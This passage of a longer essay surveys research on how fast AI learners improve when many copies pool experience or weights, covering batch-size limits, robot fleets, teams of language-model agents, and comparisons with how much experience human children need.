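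Learners that can communicate only once need much more experience in total. Hillel, Koren and colleagues (2013), in *Distributed Exploration in Multi-Armed Bandits*, study this with bandit problems, in which a player chooses repeatedly among options of unknown value. Their k players work together to find an option whose value is within ε of the best. If the players may communicate only once, they can learn √k times faster than one player, and Hillel and colleagues prove that in general this is the best possible. Ten thousand players would learn 100 times faster, but because they make trials 10,000 times as fast, they would use 100 times as much experience in total as a single player.

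With more communication, the players get the full k-fold speedup. Hillel and colleagues give an algorithm that achieves this with communication that grows only with the logarithm of 1/ε, so tightening ε from 1% to 0.01% would roughly double the communication needed.

Copies can learn more by sharing results partway through than by waiting until the end. Suppose 100 copies have 100 options to compare, and each copy can make 100 trials. If they share results only at the end, they will have made 10,000 trials, or about 100 of each option. If they also share results halfway through, they will have tried each option 50 times by then, which may be enough to rule out 90 of them. They can then spend the other 5,000 trials on the remaining 10, giving each a total of 550 trials instead of 100 and making the estimates for those options about 2.3 times as precise. A copy working alone could not have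 narrowed the options this way, because its first 50 trials would not have been enough to try all 100 options even once.

One exchange can be enough, however, when the learners don't have to decide what to try. *Distributed TD(0) with Almost No Communication* (Liu and Olshevsky, 2023) analyses agents that follow the same fixed behaviour and learn only to predict how much reward will follow from each state. Each agent learns alone, and they average their results once, at the end. Because the agents' random errors are independent, averaging partly cancels them out, so N agents can reach a given accuracy up to N times sooner than one.

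The result assumes, among other things, that each observation is independent of the last and that the runs are long. Some terms in Liu and Olshevsky's error formula don't shrink as N grows, so the more agents there are, the longer each must run before the formula guarantees the full speed-up. For one choice of step size, averaging reduces the random errors but not the error from a poor starting guess, because every agent has to correct that guess for itself.

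Copies therefore need to communicate more often when what they learn changes what they should try next. A copy learning to negotiate needs to exchange results with the others often, because what it should try this week depends on what failed last week. Training on a fixed collection of text is closer to Liu and Olshevsky's case, since the text stays the same whatever the model has learned. Part of this training is still serial, because each gradient is correct only for the weights at which it was computed.

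### Why larger batches help less and less

In ordinary training, a program averages the gradients of many examples, called a batch, before it updates the weights. When copies share weights at every step, each processes its own part of the batch, so adding copies usually means using a larger batch.

A larger batch reduces the noise that Gwern described, but each increase in size helps less as the estimate of the best direction improves. The program can't make up for this by taking one very large step, because the best direction shifts as the weights change.

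A simple relation describes the resulting trade-off between the number of training steps, S, and the number of examples, E, that a model needs to reach a given level of performance:

(S/Smin − 1) × (E/Emin − 1) = 1

In a 2018 paper on large-batch training, McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI described how batch size affects the number of steps and examples that training needs. Smin is the number of steps needed with an unlimited batch, and Emin is the number of examples needed with a very small one. Their critical batch size is Emin/Smin. At this size, training takes twice the minimum number of both steps and examples. A batch ten times smaller takes 11 times the minimum steps and 1.1 times the minimum examples. A batch ten times larger takes 1.1 times the minimum steps and 11 times the minimum examples, so nearly all the additional experience is wasted.

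This is Amdahl's law in another form. Suppose a step always takes the same time, because each additional copy brings its own hardware, and let b be the batch that one copy would use alone. With n copies the batch is n × b, and a little algebra turns the relation into Amdahl's formula with

s = b / (b + critical batch size)

If one copy used 4 documents per step and the critical batch size were 4,000, the serial fraction would be 0.1% and the speed-up could not exceed about 1,000-fold. Researchers can therefore estimate a serial fraction for this kind of learning by experiment.

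### Critical batch sizes in language models

Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025), in *Power Lines*, trained hundreds of language models and found that the 2018 relation fitted them well, except at very small batch sizes. The critical batch size grew roughly with the square root of the amount of training text and didn't depend on model size. The minimum number of steps therefore also grows roughly with the square root of the amount of text. A developer with unlimited copies who wanted to train on 100 times as much text would need about ten times as many steps in sequence. This supports Gustafson's point, since larger amounts of learning can use more copies, but the serial part grows too.

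The critical batch size also changes during training. Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, measured it in two models from the Allen Institute for AI, with 1 billion and 7 billion weights. They took checkpoints from different points in training, trained each for another 2 billion tokens (words or parts of words) at several batch sizes, and looked for the largest batch that did no noticeable harm. In both models, the critical batch size was close to zero at the start, rose quickly, and levelled off at around 4,096 documents, or nearly 17 million tokens.

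Extra copies are therefore least useful at the very beginning of training, probably because an untrained network learns the same basic things from almost any text, such as which words are common. Later, what it learns depends more on the example.

Merrill and colleagues used this to save steps. They started training the smaller model with batches of 1,024 documents and doubled the batch size twice during training. This took 43% fewer steps than keeping it at 1,024, and the final training loss, a measure of prediction error, was slightly lower. Using batches of 4,096 from the start took 75% fewer steps but ended with a slightly higher loss. On a set of question-answering tasks, the model trained with the smallest batches did best. They also found that a shortcut from the 2018 work, which estimates the critical batch size from the noise in the gradients, gave values several orders of magnitude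 too low.

Below the critical batch size, models trained with larger batches learn almost as much from the same data. *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization*, a 2026 paper, reports that models trained on 10.4 billion tokens reached almost the same loss with batches of 2 million tokens as with batches of 256,000, in an eighth as many steps.

Newer work disputes the relation for small batches, where it implies that the smallest possible batch always uses the least data. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How to Set the Batch Size for Large-Scale Pre-training?*, studied the long phase of training during which many developers now keep the step size constant. They found that small batches needed less text to reach modest levels of performance, but large batches needed less to reach better ones. They replace the relation with a curve on which data use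 is lowest at an intermediate batch size. The curve implies that each level of performance requires a certain minimum batch size, that a larger batch uses the least data, and that both sizes rise as the model improves.

Part of this could be because they used the same step size for every batch size, and a step that suits a large batch may be too long for the noisy directions that a small one gives. But Schaipp (2026), in *How to Allocate Your Tokens?*, used the best result from several step sizes for each batch size and still found that the best batch size grows with the amount of text. For ten times as much text, his formula gives a batch about 3.7 times as large and 2.7 times as many steps. It adds separate penalties for small batches and for few steps, so even an unlimited batch can't make up for too few steps. However, his fits to two collections of training runs disagreed about other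 parts of the formula, including the error that would remain with unlimited data and an unlimited model.

These corrections mostly favor pooled learners. Late in training, a larger batch may save both time and experience, at least until it passes the best size. But the corrections don't remove the lower limit on the number of steps.

### Batches of attempts

In reinforcement learning, a batch consists of the system's own attempts at a task. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?*, trained a language model at the Chinese company Tencent until it scored about 77% on competition mathematics. With 1,024 answers per update, this took 120 sequential updates. With 8,192 answers per update, eight times as many, it took only 15 updates, an eighth as many, so the total number of answers was the same, about 123,000.

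Beyond this point the returns diminished. The model needed 12 updates with 16,384 answers per update and 6 with 32,768, but in both cases the total rose to about 197,000 answers, 1.6 times as many as before. These totals are approximate because Li and colleagues tested the models only at intervals. The step size mattered too. When they doubled the batch of 1,024 answers without increasing the step size, the model needed 67% more answers.

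The number of updates fell much more than the training time. Going from 1,024 answers per update to 8,192 only reduced the training time from 11.9 hours to 8.4, because Li and colleagues used the same hardware throughout and the machines still had to produce as many answers in total. To get closer to an eightfold speed-up, a developer would also have to add machines.

Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, give a formula for how closely an update based on B attempts points in the right direction:

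agreement ≈ c / √(1 + v/B)

An agreement of 1 means the update points in exactly the right direction, and v measures how noisy a single attempt is. If c is 1, the agreement is 0.10 when B is a hundredth of v, 0.71 when B equals v, and 0.995 when B is a hundred times v. The second hundredfold increase in attempts improves the update much less than the first. The ceiling, c, falls below 1 if the learning method has a systematic error, for example because it relies on another network's inaccurate predictions of reward. Adding copies can average out noise but can't correct this kind of error, because all the copies share it.

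Longer tasks tend to be noisier, because a single reward at the end gives little information about which of many actions earned it. Wei and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the noise grows at most in proportion to the number of actions. They also compare a method that uses predicted rewards, which reduces noise but introduces error, with a noisier method that doesn't use them. On a simulated pendulum with 5 actions per attempt, the noisier method needed a batch size of 4 to overtake the version that relied most on predictions. It needed 256 with 25 actions and 65,536 with 200.

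A long task can therefore benefit from more copies than a short one, but each attempt also takes longer. If the noise does grow in proportion to the number of actions, a task with ten times as many actions can make use of about ten times as many copies, but each round of attempts still takes ten times as long.

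## Experiments with learners that share experience

To measure a speed-up, researchers have to train the same system once with a single learner and once with copies that share experience. Most experiments leave out the single-learner run, which is slow and produces a worse system.

### Simulated worlds

Pooled learning first became famous through video games. DeepMind's AlphaStar learned the strategy game StarCraft II and OpenAI Five learned the team game Dota 2, both by playing a very large number of games at once. By 2019, AlphaStar had reached grandmaster level and OpenAI Five had beaten the reigning world champions. In 2021, Rudin and colleagues used the same approach to train many simulated four-legged robots at once, and the robots learned to walk within minutes.

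Simulated copies need only computing power, and each can run faster than real time. The 360 copies of Ape-X together played about 50,000 frames a second, while an Atari console shows 60. They therefore played roughly 830 hours of games every hour, more than two hours per copy.

In *Sharing Lifelong Reinforcement Learning Knowledge via Modulating Masks*, Nath, Peridis and colleagues (2023) compared groups of 4 and 12 simulated agents with a single agent. All the agents had the same network with fixed random weights. For each task, an agent learned a mask, which switches some of the network's connections on and others off. Each mask holds the skill for only one task, so agents can share it separately, much like the self-contained skill modules Sotala imagined.

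When an agent started a task, and from time to time while working on it, it requested the other agents' performance on that task. Those that did at least 10% better replied, and the requesting agent copied the best one's mask and kept improving it. The agents did no averaging, so a rare success could spread through the group undiluted.

The larger experiment had 16 tasks, each requiring an agent to find a reward at the end of branching paths. Each agent worked through 64 periods of 12,800 steps, with one task per period. That gave the single agent about 820,000 steps of experience, the group of 4 about 3.3 million and the group of 12 about 9.8 million. Another agent, which did no learning, collected masks from the others and tested them on all 16 tasks. Nath and colleagues measured time in rounds of these tests rather than in minutes.

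For most skill levels above about 30%, the groups' speed-up was larger than their number of agents. For example, the group of 4 often reached a given level more than 4 times as fast as the single agent. In a second experiment, with only three tasks in a small grid world, the speed-ups were mostly smaller than the number of agents. But the group of 12 avoided a poor solution in which both the single agent and the group of 4 got stuck.

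Much of the speed-up on the 16 tasks probably came from dividing them among the agents. If 12 agents each draw a task at random, together they cover eight or nine tasks in the first period. A single agent needs about 12 periods to cover as many. No task depended on another, so the group had to learn almost nothing in sequence. With three tasks and 12 agents, most agents were repeating what another was already doing.

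Nath and colleagues sort the possible results into four classes. If one agent takes time T to learn a set of tasks, then n agents may take:

- about T, because they don't communicate and nobody combines what they learn;
- less than T but more than T/n, because they benefit from each other but waste some of their experience;
- about T/n, so that the gain in speed makes up for the whole cost of the extra agents;
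- less than T/n, for example when rewards are rare and a parallel search finds them sooner.

Amdahl's law rules out the last class because it assumes that the copies divide a fixed amount of work, but learning doesn't always work that way. A single learner can spend most of its time stuck on a poor solution, and if it never gets out, the group's speed-up has no finite value. A speed-up of more than n can therefore mean that the single learner was unlucky or badly suited to the task, so it's worth checking how it failed before extending the result to more copies.

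The group needed very little communication. When Nath and colleagues blocked most messages at random, so that each agent sent about 136 queries instead of 2,700, the number of masks an agent received fell only from 28 to 16. Performance hardly suffered until they cut communication off completely. But the agents had an easier problem than they would have in real jobs, because the experimenters told them which task they were facing. An agent in a new job would first have to work out which of the others' skills applied.

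### Robots that practise in real time

A robot arm can't practise faster than it can move, so the only way to gather more experience in an hour is to use more robots. In 2016, Levine and colleagues had a group of robot arms practise grasping and trained one network on all their attempts. MT-Opt, a system from 2021, also shared experience between different tasks.

Recent experiments begin with a vision-language-action model, a network that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. The model has already learned from many recordings of robots at work, and further practice makes it more reliable.

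*SOP* (2026) compares a group of physical robots that share experience with a single robot. The two-armed robots stocked shop shelves, fridges and freezers. Each sent its recorded attempts to a central learner, received new weights within seconds or tens of seconds, and began using them between attempts. People took control when a robot was about to fail, and the learner also trained on their corrections.

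One robot took 173.6 minutes to reach a success rate of 80%. Two robots reached it 1.4 times as fast, in 126.5 minutes, and four reached it 2.4 times as fast, in 71.7 minutes. The total experience across all robots was 2.9 hours with one robot, 4.2 with two and 4.8 with four, so four robots needed about 1.65 times as much experience as one to reach the same skill. After three hours, the success rates were 80.5% with one robot, 88.7% with two and 92.5% with four.

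*SOP* describes the speed-up as approximately linear, but four robots reached the target only 2.4 times as fast as one. Amdahl's law gives a serial fraction of 46% for two robots and 22% for four. The 46% figure would limit the speed-up to 2.2 with any number of robots, but four robots exceeded that. These estimates are too rough to predict the speed-up with a hundred robots. The single robot finished with a success rate of 80.5%, barely above the target, so a small error in measuring that rate could greatly change its time and both speed-ups. Extra robots may also have brought extra human corrections, in which case part of the gain came from more teaching.

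The model's earlier training made a large difference. The researchers trained three versions on an eighth, half and all of about 160 hours of recordings. The versions trained on more recordings started at a higher level and were still ahead after practice. For the middle version, another 80 hours of human demonstrations raised the success rate only from 57.6% to 61.2%, while three hours of practice with corrections raised it from 57.1% to 80.0%. Experts demonstrating a task seldom get into the situations that a half-trained robot does.

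In the largest experiment, ten robots shared experience from stocking shelves, folding laundry and assembling boxes. After three hours, or 30 robot-hours, one model succeeded in 94% to 98% of attempts at each task. The experiment had no single-robot run for comparison, so the speed-up from sharing can't be calculated.

### Ninety-six robots for a day

*Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) describes a much larger group. In the hardest task, a two-armed robot had to put a manual, a cable, a charger, a phone case and a phone in a box and close the lid, which took two to three minutes. The robots had first learned from human demonstrations and corrections. After that, people only marked each attempt as a success or a failure, put the objects back and watched for safety.

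The robots sent their experience to a central learner, which imitated only successful attempts and used failures to choose which parts of those successes to emphasize. For each failure, a program took up to three seconds of images and joint positions from shortly before the end of the attempt and searched the whole fleet's successes for the most similar moments. The learner then trained more often on what the successful robots had done at those moments. If one robot dropped a cable, for example, the learner could train more on how another robot had held on to one.

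The researchers trained with fleets of different sizes and gave each robot the same amount of practice time, in runs of seven to eight hours. They tested every resulting model 120 times, on two robots not used in the training. Before this practice, the model succeeded in 79.2% of tests.

| Robots in training | Success rate | Failures in 120 tests |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 50.8% | 59 |
| 8 | 70.8% | 35 |
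| 16 | 86.7% | 16 |
| 32 | 92.5% | 9 |
| 64 | 95.0% | 6 |
| 96 | 98.3% | 2 |

Increasing the fleet from 16 robots to 96 cut failures to an eighth. The gains show no clear sign of levelling off, although the fleets of 64 and 96 differed by only four failed tests. This resembles Gustafson's case, in which extra processors solve a larger problem in the same time. The experiment didn't measure a speed-up, because nobody ran this method on a single robot or timed how long each fleet took to reach a fixed level of skill.

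With four or eight robots, practice made the model worse. The researchers suggest that a small fleet's successes were too similar to cover the ways the model failed. This problem was more extreme in an earlier stage of training, in which people corrected the robots. On a task that required screwing together a stool, corrections collected on one robot reduced the success rate on the test robots from 63.3% to 1.7%. The model had probably adapted to that robot's workplace and its operator's habits.

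Sixteen robots gave the learner 16 times as much experience, and that experience was also more varied because the robots differed from one another. The experiment can't separate the effects of variety and quantity, because both grew with the fleet. A fair test would give one robot as much practice as the 96 had together, about 660 hours, which would take almost four weeks without a break.

How the learner used its experience affected success more than how much experience it had. With 16 robots, the success rate fell from 86.7% to 64.2% when the researchers stopped using failures to choose what to study. Increasing the number of robots from 16 to 96 changed the rate by less. The success rate also varied with how often the robots received new weights. It was 86.7% with updates every 500 training steps, 80.0% with updates every 1,500 and 75.0% with updates every 100. The difference between 500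 and 1,500 could be chance, but the result for 100 suggests that more frequent exchange isn't always better. The researchers think that very short intervals leave too little time to gather experience with each version of the model.

The run with 96 robots lasted from 10:37 to 18:30, with an hour off for the operators' lunch, and produced 9,834 attempts. On average, only 65 robots were moving, since the others were waiting for someone to reset the objects or were out of order. Something in the fleet broke down about every 22 minutes. The system restarted the affected robots while the others carried on, so faults took up only 1.3% of the robots' time.

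The robots also worked at very different speeds. One completed 45 attempts and another completed 222. The researchers calculated from the recorded times that the fleet would have made only a third as many attempts if every update had waited for each robot to finish one. Simulated copies can also wait for one another, but they don't need a person to pick up a dropped charger.

The final model did better at packing phones than six people who controlled the same kind of robot remotely. These operators succeeded in 75% of attempts on average, with individual rates from 25% to 95%. People packing phones by hand would be a harder standard to meet. The researchers trained a separate model for each of their five tasks, so training a robot to pack phones did not teach it anything about folding shirts.

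Longer tasks can add delays within the learning method itself. In *Learning While Deploying* (2026), 16 robots shared experience across eight tasks. The longer ones, such as brewing tea and mixing cocktails, took three to five minutes and gave a reward only at the end. The system learned to predict success from each moment of a task, but a basic update carried information about a success back by only one short burst of actions. To speed this up when training on old recordings, the researchers made each update reach back ten bursts. Reaching back that far worked less well during live practice, possibly because the records mixed the robots' own actions with human corrections. More robots produce more successes, but it still takes a series of updates to carry information about each success back to the start of the task.

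### Training on distant machines

The robots pooled experience, but developers of language models more often pool weights. DiLoCo is a method for doing this across distant groups of machines, with each group training alone for many steps between exchanges. In the experiment described earlier, two machines that exchanged data every 128 steps predicted text only slightly worse than two that did so at every step.

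Newer versions try to reduce the time that machines spend waiting. Each exchange brings the groups' weights back into complete agreement, and a failed exchange can make training unstable. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) replaces complete agreement with approximate agreement and does part of the mixing while the machines train. *Not Every Sync Is Safe* (2026) deals with machines that both train and serve users, and looks for moments when an exchange won't disrupt the service.

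These methods make it practical for copies in different cities to pool weights. It is less clear how well they would work for copies learning jobs, which would need to exchange results more often than machines training on a fixed collection of text. For example, a robot that keeps dropping the charger may go on dropping it for the next hour unless it receives what the others have learned.

### Teams of language-model agents

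Language-model agents can share solutions and notes without changes to their weights. *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (Tan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested whether four agents make better use of a fixed budget than one. An agent proposed a solution, a program scored it, and the agent tried to improve on it. The tasks were a programming contest problem, a short program for a simulated processor, a grid puzzle, and a script that trains a small language model in five minutes.

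The experiment compared three arrangements. In the first, one agent worked in a single long session. In the second, four agents worked separately and divided the budget between them. In the third, four agents could read each other's solutions and scores, and three times during the run they all forgot everything except the best solution so far. Every arrangement used the same model and cost the same, $40 for the processor task and $20 for each of the other tasks. The table gives the average final result of three runs.

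| Task | One agent | Four separate agents | Four agents that share and forget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming contest (thousands of points, higher is better) | 795 | 964 | 1,103 |
| Processor program (clock cycles, lower is better) | 1,426 | 1,220 | 1,097 |
| Grid puzzle (points, higher is better) | 64.0 | 70.2 | 80.8 |
| Language-model training (error, lower is better) | 0.980 | 0.980 | 0.961 |

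Four separate agents scored 21% higher than a single agent on the programming contest but no better on language-model training. The four agents learned nothing from each other, so the gain came from making four attempts and keeping the best. The single agent's contest results varied widely, and its best run scored 961, almost exactly the average for four separate agents. Tests of a pooled system should therefore compare it with the best of several separate learners as well as with a single learner.

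Tan and colleagues kept total spending equal, so their results don't give a figure for speed-up either. Four agents that each spend a quarter of the money might finish in about a quarter of the time, but they didn't measure how long the runs took.

Progress slowed sharply in most runs. During the second half of the budget, the four separate agents improved their contest score by only 1.2% and their processor program by 2.4%, though they kept improving on the grid puzzle. Communication didn't prevent the slowdown. Before the first forgetting, the agents that could read each other's work were 13% ahead of the separate agents on the grid puzzle at the same cost, but slightly behind on the programming contest.

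Tan and colleagues tested the effect of forgetting by giving each agent 30 more proposals in contest runs that had stalled. When the agents kept their history, one agent gained 1.6%, four separate agents gained 1.9% and four communicating agents gained 1.4%. When they kept only their best solution, the gains were 4.5%, 7.0% and 9.2% respectively, and the runs cost a little more than half as much because a shorter history costs less to process. The communicating agents' lead over the separate agents is uncertain, because their gains varied a lot and there were only three runs of each kind. Nobody repeated this comparison on the other three tasks.

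The agents' records show that they went wrong by making smaller changes and reasoning less before each one as their sessions grew longer. In the communicating team, the typical change on the contest problem shrank from about 150 lines of code to 30. On the processor task, the single agents produced no new solution in 532 of 763 turns, and they ended nearly all of those 532 by declaring that they could make no further progress. One agent said it had reached the practical limit at 1,710 clock cycles, but it later reached 1,644, and the best team reached 1,077.

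One run on the processor task shows how forgetting and sharing can work together. The team had stalled at 1,201 cycles. After the forgetting, a fresh agent tried a completely different way of reading the data. Its first version was slower, at 1,409 cycles, and its second only matched the old result. The agent then added a small trick from another agent's code and got down to 1,136 cycles. An agent with a long history of failed attempts might not have tried the new method, and one working alone might have given up on it.

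This result is a problem for memory sharing because a common store of notes can hold copies back even if every note is accurate. A long list of things that failed makes the copies less likely to try anything bold. Tan and colleagues also point to earlier studies in which communication made agents' proposals more alike. This happens as soon as the agents read each other's full solutions, while the benefit of spreading good ideas builds up over a long run. A pooled system would need a way to pass on what works without making all its copies approach problems the same way.

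The gains from forgetting also shrank with each repetition. On the programming contest, the first forgetting raised the average score by 11.2%, the second by 4.8% and the third by 1.7%. One would expect this as solutions get close to the best possible, and it would happen to any learner on a task with a fixed maximum score.

### What these experiments can show about general learning

Simulation is the best place to measure how the speed-up grows with the number of copies, because it is practical to run the slow experiment with one learner and to repeat it. Nath and colleagues did both, but their agents could learn the tasks in any order, whereas general learning includes skills that build on others. To measure the serial fraction of general learning, researchers would need a set of tasks in which the eighth is impossible without the first seven. Twelve agents couldn't start by dividing up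 such a set, so the speed-up might be far below 12.

Experiments with physical robots show that pooling experience still works when practice takes real time, is interrupted by breakdowns and requires people to tidy up. However, the robots did tasks whose results arrived within minutes, which let each of the 96 robots make about 100 attempts in a day. If each result took six months, one robot would need 50 years to make 100 attempts in sequence. The robots also started from models that people had already taught the task, so their progress is a better guide to how fast a trained worker becomes reliable than to how fast a beginner learns a trade.

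Agents start out closest to general ability, because the model behind them was trained on text about nearly everything. But their weights don't change, so a new agent inherits a better program but none of the skill that went into writing it. The slowdown that Tan and colleagues measured shows the effect of long histories on a current model. A learner that stored its experience in its weights might avoid that slowdown but have other problems, such as catastrophic forgetting.

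A stronger test would start with a learner that knows little, let it change its weights, and measure how long it takes to learn skills that depend on each other, first alone and then with copies. Until someone runs this test, the clearest speed-up on physical machines is 2.4 times, from four robots learning a task they already partly knew.

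## Comparisons with human development

A child is the only known learner that starts with very little and reliably becomes competent at almost everything people do. Writers have therefore used childhood to estimate how much computing and experience a general learner would need. To convert either estimate into wall-clock time, they must make assumptions about what a machine could do faster than a child.

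### The lifetime anchor

In a 2020 draft report on when AI might transform the world, the researcher Ajeya Cotra included an estimate called the lifetime anchor. Byrnes (2021), in *Brain-inspired AGI and the “lifetime anchor”*, explains how it works. Matching a human brain takes roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, a figure close to the middle estimate in a report by Joe Carlsmith. Thirty years is about 10⁹ seconds, so growing up takes

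10¹⁵ operations per second × 10⁹ seconds = 10²⁴ operations

Cotra put the cost of this much computing at about 10 million dollars in 2019. Greenblatt's figure for a lifetime is 3 × 10²³ operations, about a third as much computing.

Cotra doubted that a machine could learn with so little computation. She multiplied the total by a factor centred on 1,000, partly because many models already needed far more data than a person sees in a lifetime. That gives about 10²⁷ operations. She still gave the lifetime anchor only 5% of the weight in her forecast, arguing that rich companies could already have paid for training on roughly this scale and none had produced an AI that transformed the world.

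Byrnes replies that no company could have used a learning algorithm that nobody had discovered. In his article, he assumes that human intelligence depends on such an algorithm, that it differs fundamentally from those in today's neural networks, and that people will eventually discover it. He doesn't fully believe these assumptions. If they hold, he expects Cotra's factor to be far below 1, because programmers could write the algorithm directly instead of simulating brain cells. Similarly, a laptop can multiply two numbers far faster than it can simulate every transistor in a pocket calculator doing the same multiplication.

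Byrnes converted operations into time using AlphaStar, which by his figures took 14 days and 10²³ operations to train. Ten times as many operations at the same rate would take 140 days. The learner would experience about 80 seconds for every second of real time, so a 16-hour waking day would pass in 12 minutes.

Small changes to the inputs make a large difference to the estimate. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, a 2026 essay, gives AlphaStar's training time as 44 days, though this may be for a later version. If that run also took 10²³ operations, Byrnes's method would give 440 days. With Cotra's factor of 1,000, the machines in Byrnes's example would need about 380 years instead of 140 days. A developer could get back to 140 days only by using a thousand times as much hardware, and only if the work could be split across all of it.

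The estimate also assumes that a childhood's worth of learning could be split across chips as well as AlphaStar's training was. AlphaStar played many games at once, whereas a childhood is more like one very long game. If copies of a brain-like learner couldn't combine what they learned, the developer would have to split the simulation of a single brain across the chips instead.

Byrnes thinks a learner that had to live through its experiences in order could still learn quickly. One estimate he found implied that supercomputers in 2015 couldn't quite move signals quickly enough to simulate a brain in real time. But most connections in a brain are short, so most signals would stay on one chip, and he calculates that traffic between chips would be roughly a thousand times lower than that estimate. Chips are also about 10 million times faster than brain cells, so even if engineers were 100,000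 times worse than the brain at dividing up the work, they could still run the simulation 100 times faster than a brain. By this argument the learner could finish in months, though Byrnes says he is no expert on parallel computing.

A physical body would be a bigger obstacle, because faster chips don't make objects fall faster. If a learner needed 30,000 hours of practice with real objects, one robot would take 3.4 years without a break. A hundred robots that pooled their experience could divide those hours among them. But if each stage of practice depended on the one before, neither more robots nor faster chips would shorten it.

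Byrnes thinks this combination is highly unlikely. He expects a learner to get most of its experience from videos, books and virtual worlds, which a computer can speed up, and to need relatively little physical practice at the end. His evidence is that people quickly learn to get around in virtual reality after a lifetime in the real world. The shop-stocking robots described earlier partly fit this view. They improved greatly within three hours of practice, but they had first learned from recordings of robots working at normal speed.

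### Counting words and miles

Language is the easiest kind of experience to compare, because researchers can count words for both children and language models. *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models* (Frank, 2023) estimates that a child hears at most about a million words a month, or 60 million by the age of 5. A 20-year-old who has read two or three books a week for years may have reached 400 million. A child who hears little speech may hear only 6 million words by the age of 5, yet will still be able to learn a new board game at school. Frank wrote in 2023 that models trained on human amounts of language produced incoherent text at best.

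Patel, in *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026), estimates that a person takes in about 200 million tokens by adulthood. According to *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, developers trained leading open models on 15 to 40 trillion tokens, which is 75,000 to 200,000 times as many. Patel puts the ratio at close to a million, which fits only the top of the range he gives for frontier models. The main stage of training takes weeks or months, so a language model can process tens of thousands of childhoods' worth of language within about a year, even if it is much less sample-efficient than a child.

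At first sight, the gap is even larger for driving. Patel says a teenager needs about 20 hours of practice, which is 600 miles at 30 miles an hour. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* reports that Waymo's cars have driven about 200 million miles autonomously and that Tesla's customers have driven 10 billion with its supervised system. These distances are about 330,000 and 17 million times the teenager's.

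Patel says that machines have needed at least 1,000 to 10,000 times more data than a teenager to learn to drive, even if the teenager's previous 16 years count as practice. Sixteen years contain about 93,000 waking hours, equivalent to 2.8 million miles at 30 miles per hour. Tesla's total is about 3,600 times that, which is within Patel's range, but Waymo's road mileage is only about 70 times as much. Waymo also trains on billions of simulated miles, and counting them would bring its total much closer to Tesla's. Miles driven are a crude measure of training data, because a company need not train on all of them.

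### Does earlier experience explain the gap?

*Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* argues that most such comparisons are unfair, because they set people with years of experience against networks that start from random weights. It cites a 2018 experiment in which Dubey and colleagues changed the appearance of a simple video game to remove clues that players normally rely on, such as what looks like a ladder or a monster. When the researchers hid the main clues about objects all at once, people took over 20 minutes to finish, up from under 2. Hiding such clues had little effect on a learning program in a smaller game, because the program had never relied on them. Language models also learn some things quickly after training, and can often pick up a new notation from a single example.

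Patel replies that educated people still learn far more efficiently than trained models. Developers pay hundreds of experts to produce examples for each skill they want a model to have, while a programmer can learn another programming language without a hundred professors. In reinforcement learning, a model may make hundreds or thousands of attempts at a textbook problem that a student might do once or twice.

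In the discussion under the essay, Byrnes agreed that a teenager's earlier life should count, but pointed out that nobody can give a general learning algorithm the equivalent of 18 years of videos, books and virtual worlds and then teach it to drive in 30 hours. He thought that if anyone could, someone would have done that instead of what Waymo and Tesla did. The essayist accepted that some ideas were still missing, but gave a 60% chance that a much larger version of an existing game-playing method could learn from about two years of varied driving to drive as well as a person.

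Evolution may also have prepared people to learn quickly. *Meta-learners' learning dynamics are unlike learners'* (2019) describes networks that train at length on many related tasks and can then learn a new one from few examples, but only within one domain. If evolution did something similar for people, the domain must have been very broad, since people can learn to drive cars and write software, which their distant ancestors never did.

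Patel doubts that evolution stored much knowledge directly in the genome. He puts the human genome at 3 gigabytes, of which 1–2% codes for proteins, whereas the weights of a frontier model take up terabytes. He thinks evolution more likely found good learning rules and goals, and left the equivalent of the weights to be learned in each lifetime. If so, developers would have to find the rules only once. Every later system could start with them, so each training run wouldn't have to repeat billions of years of evolution.

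Children also see, hear and touch the world, so counting only words understates their experience. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* estimates that the eyes of a 12-year-old have sent the brain about 2.4 × 10¹⁵ bits, around 15 times the information in the text used to train a large model. But much of what a child sees is the same from one moment to the next. Patel and Byrnes point out that people born blind miss nearly all of this data and are just as intelligent. Gwern, in *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, similarly notes that deaf and blind people often have a normal ability to solve unfamiliar problems. Gwern also considers whether children learn efficiently because they choose what to explore. In theory that could explain the whole gap, but Gwern doesn't find children's choices very impressive.

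The brain's size may also help, since it has around 150 trillion connections and larger networks generally need less data to reach the same performance. Patel argues that size can't explain most of the gap. In the usual formula for a language model's error, one part falls as the model grows and another falls as the training data grows. An infinitely large model would remove only the first part. A developer could then cut the training data until the total error rose back to its original level, but Patel calculates that this would reduce the data needed only about tenfold. The gap in words would still be 7,500 to 20,000 times.

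Machines can also practise on experience they simulate themselves. EfficientZero V2 learns to predict what will happen in a video game and uses the predictions to plan its moves. After about two hours of play on each of 26 Atari games, it beat the human score on 15. It did far worse than people on others, in one case scoring 100 points where a person scored about 70,000. Byrnes objects that simulated practice still counts. If a program needed 100 real games of chess to learn the rules and then simulated 40 million more, he would still want to know about the 40 million.

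The difference between real and imagined practice matters a great deal for estimates of wall-clock time, though, because a computer can speed up only imagined practice. A learner that still needed 1,000 times a person's real experience would have to gather 30,000 years of it to match a 30-year-old. Ten thousand copies could gather that much in three years at human speed, if none of the learning had to happen in sequence. If they needed only as much real experience as a person, they would take about a day.

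### Why childhood is so long

Human children take much longer to grow up than other apes do. If they need that time to learn, a machine might need a long time too, but we can infer little about machines from the delay if it has to do with growing a body.

In *Metabolic costs and evolutionary implications of human brain development* (2014), Kuzawa, Chugani and colleagues used existing brain scans to calculate how much glucose the brain uses from birth to adulthood. The brain's glucose use was equivalent to 52.5% of the body's resting energy use in newborn boys and 59.8% in newborn girls, and rose in childhood to about 66% in boys and 65% in girls. Children's bodies grew most slowly at the ages when their brains took the largest share. The researchers concluded that the body has to grow more slowly because the developing brain needs so much energy.

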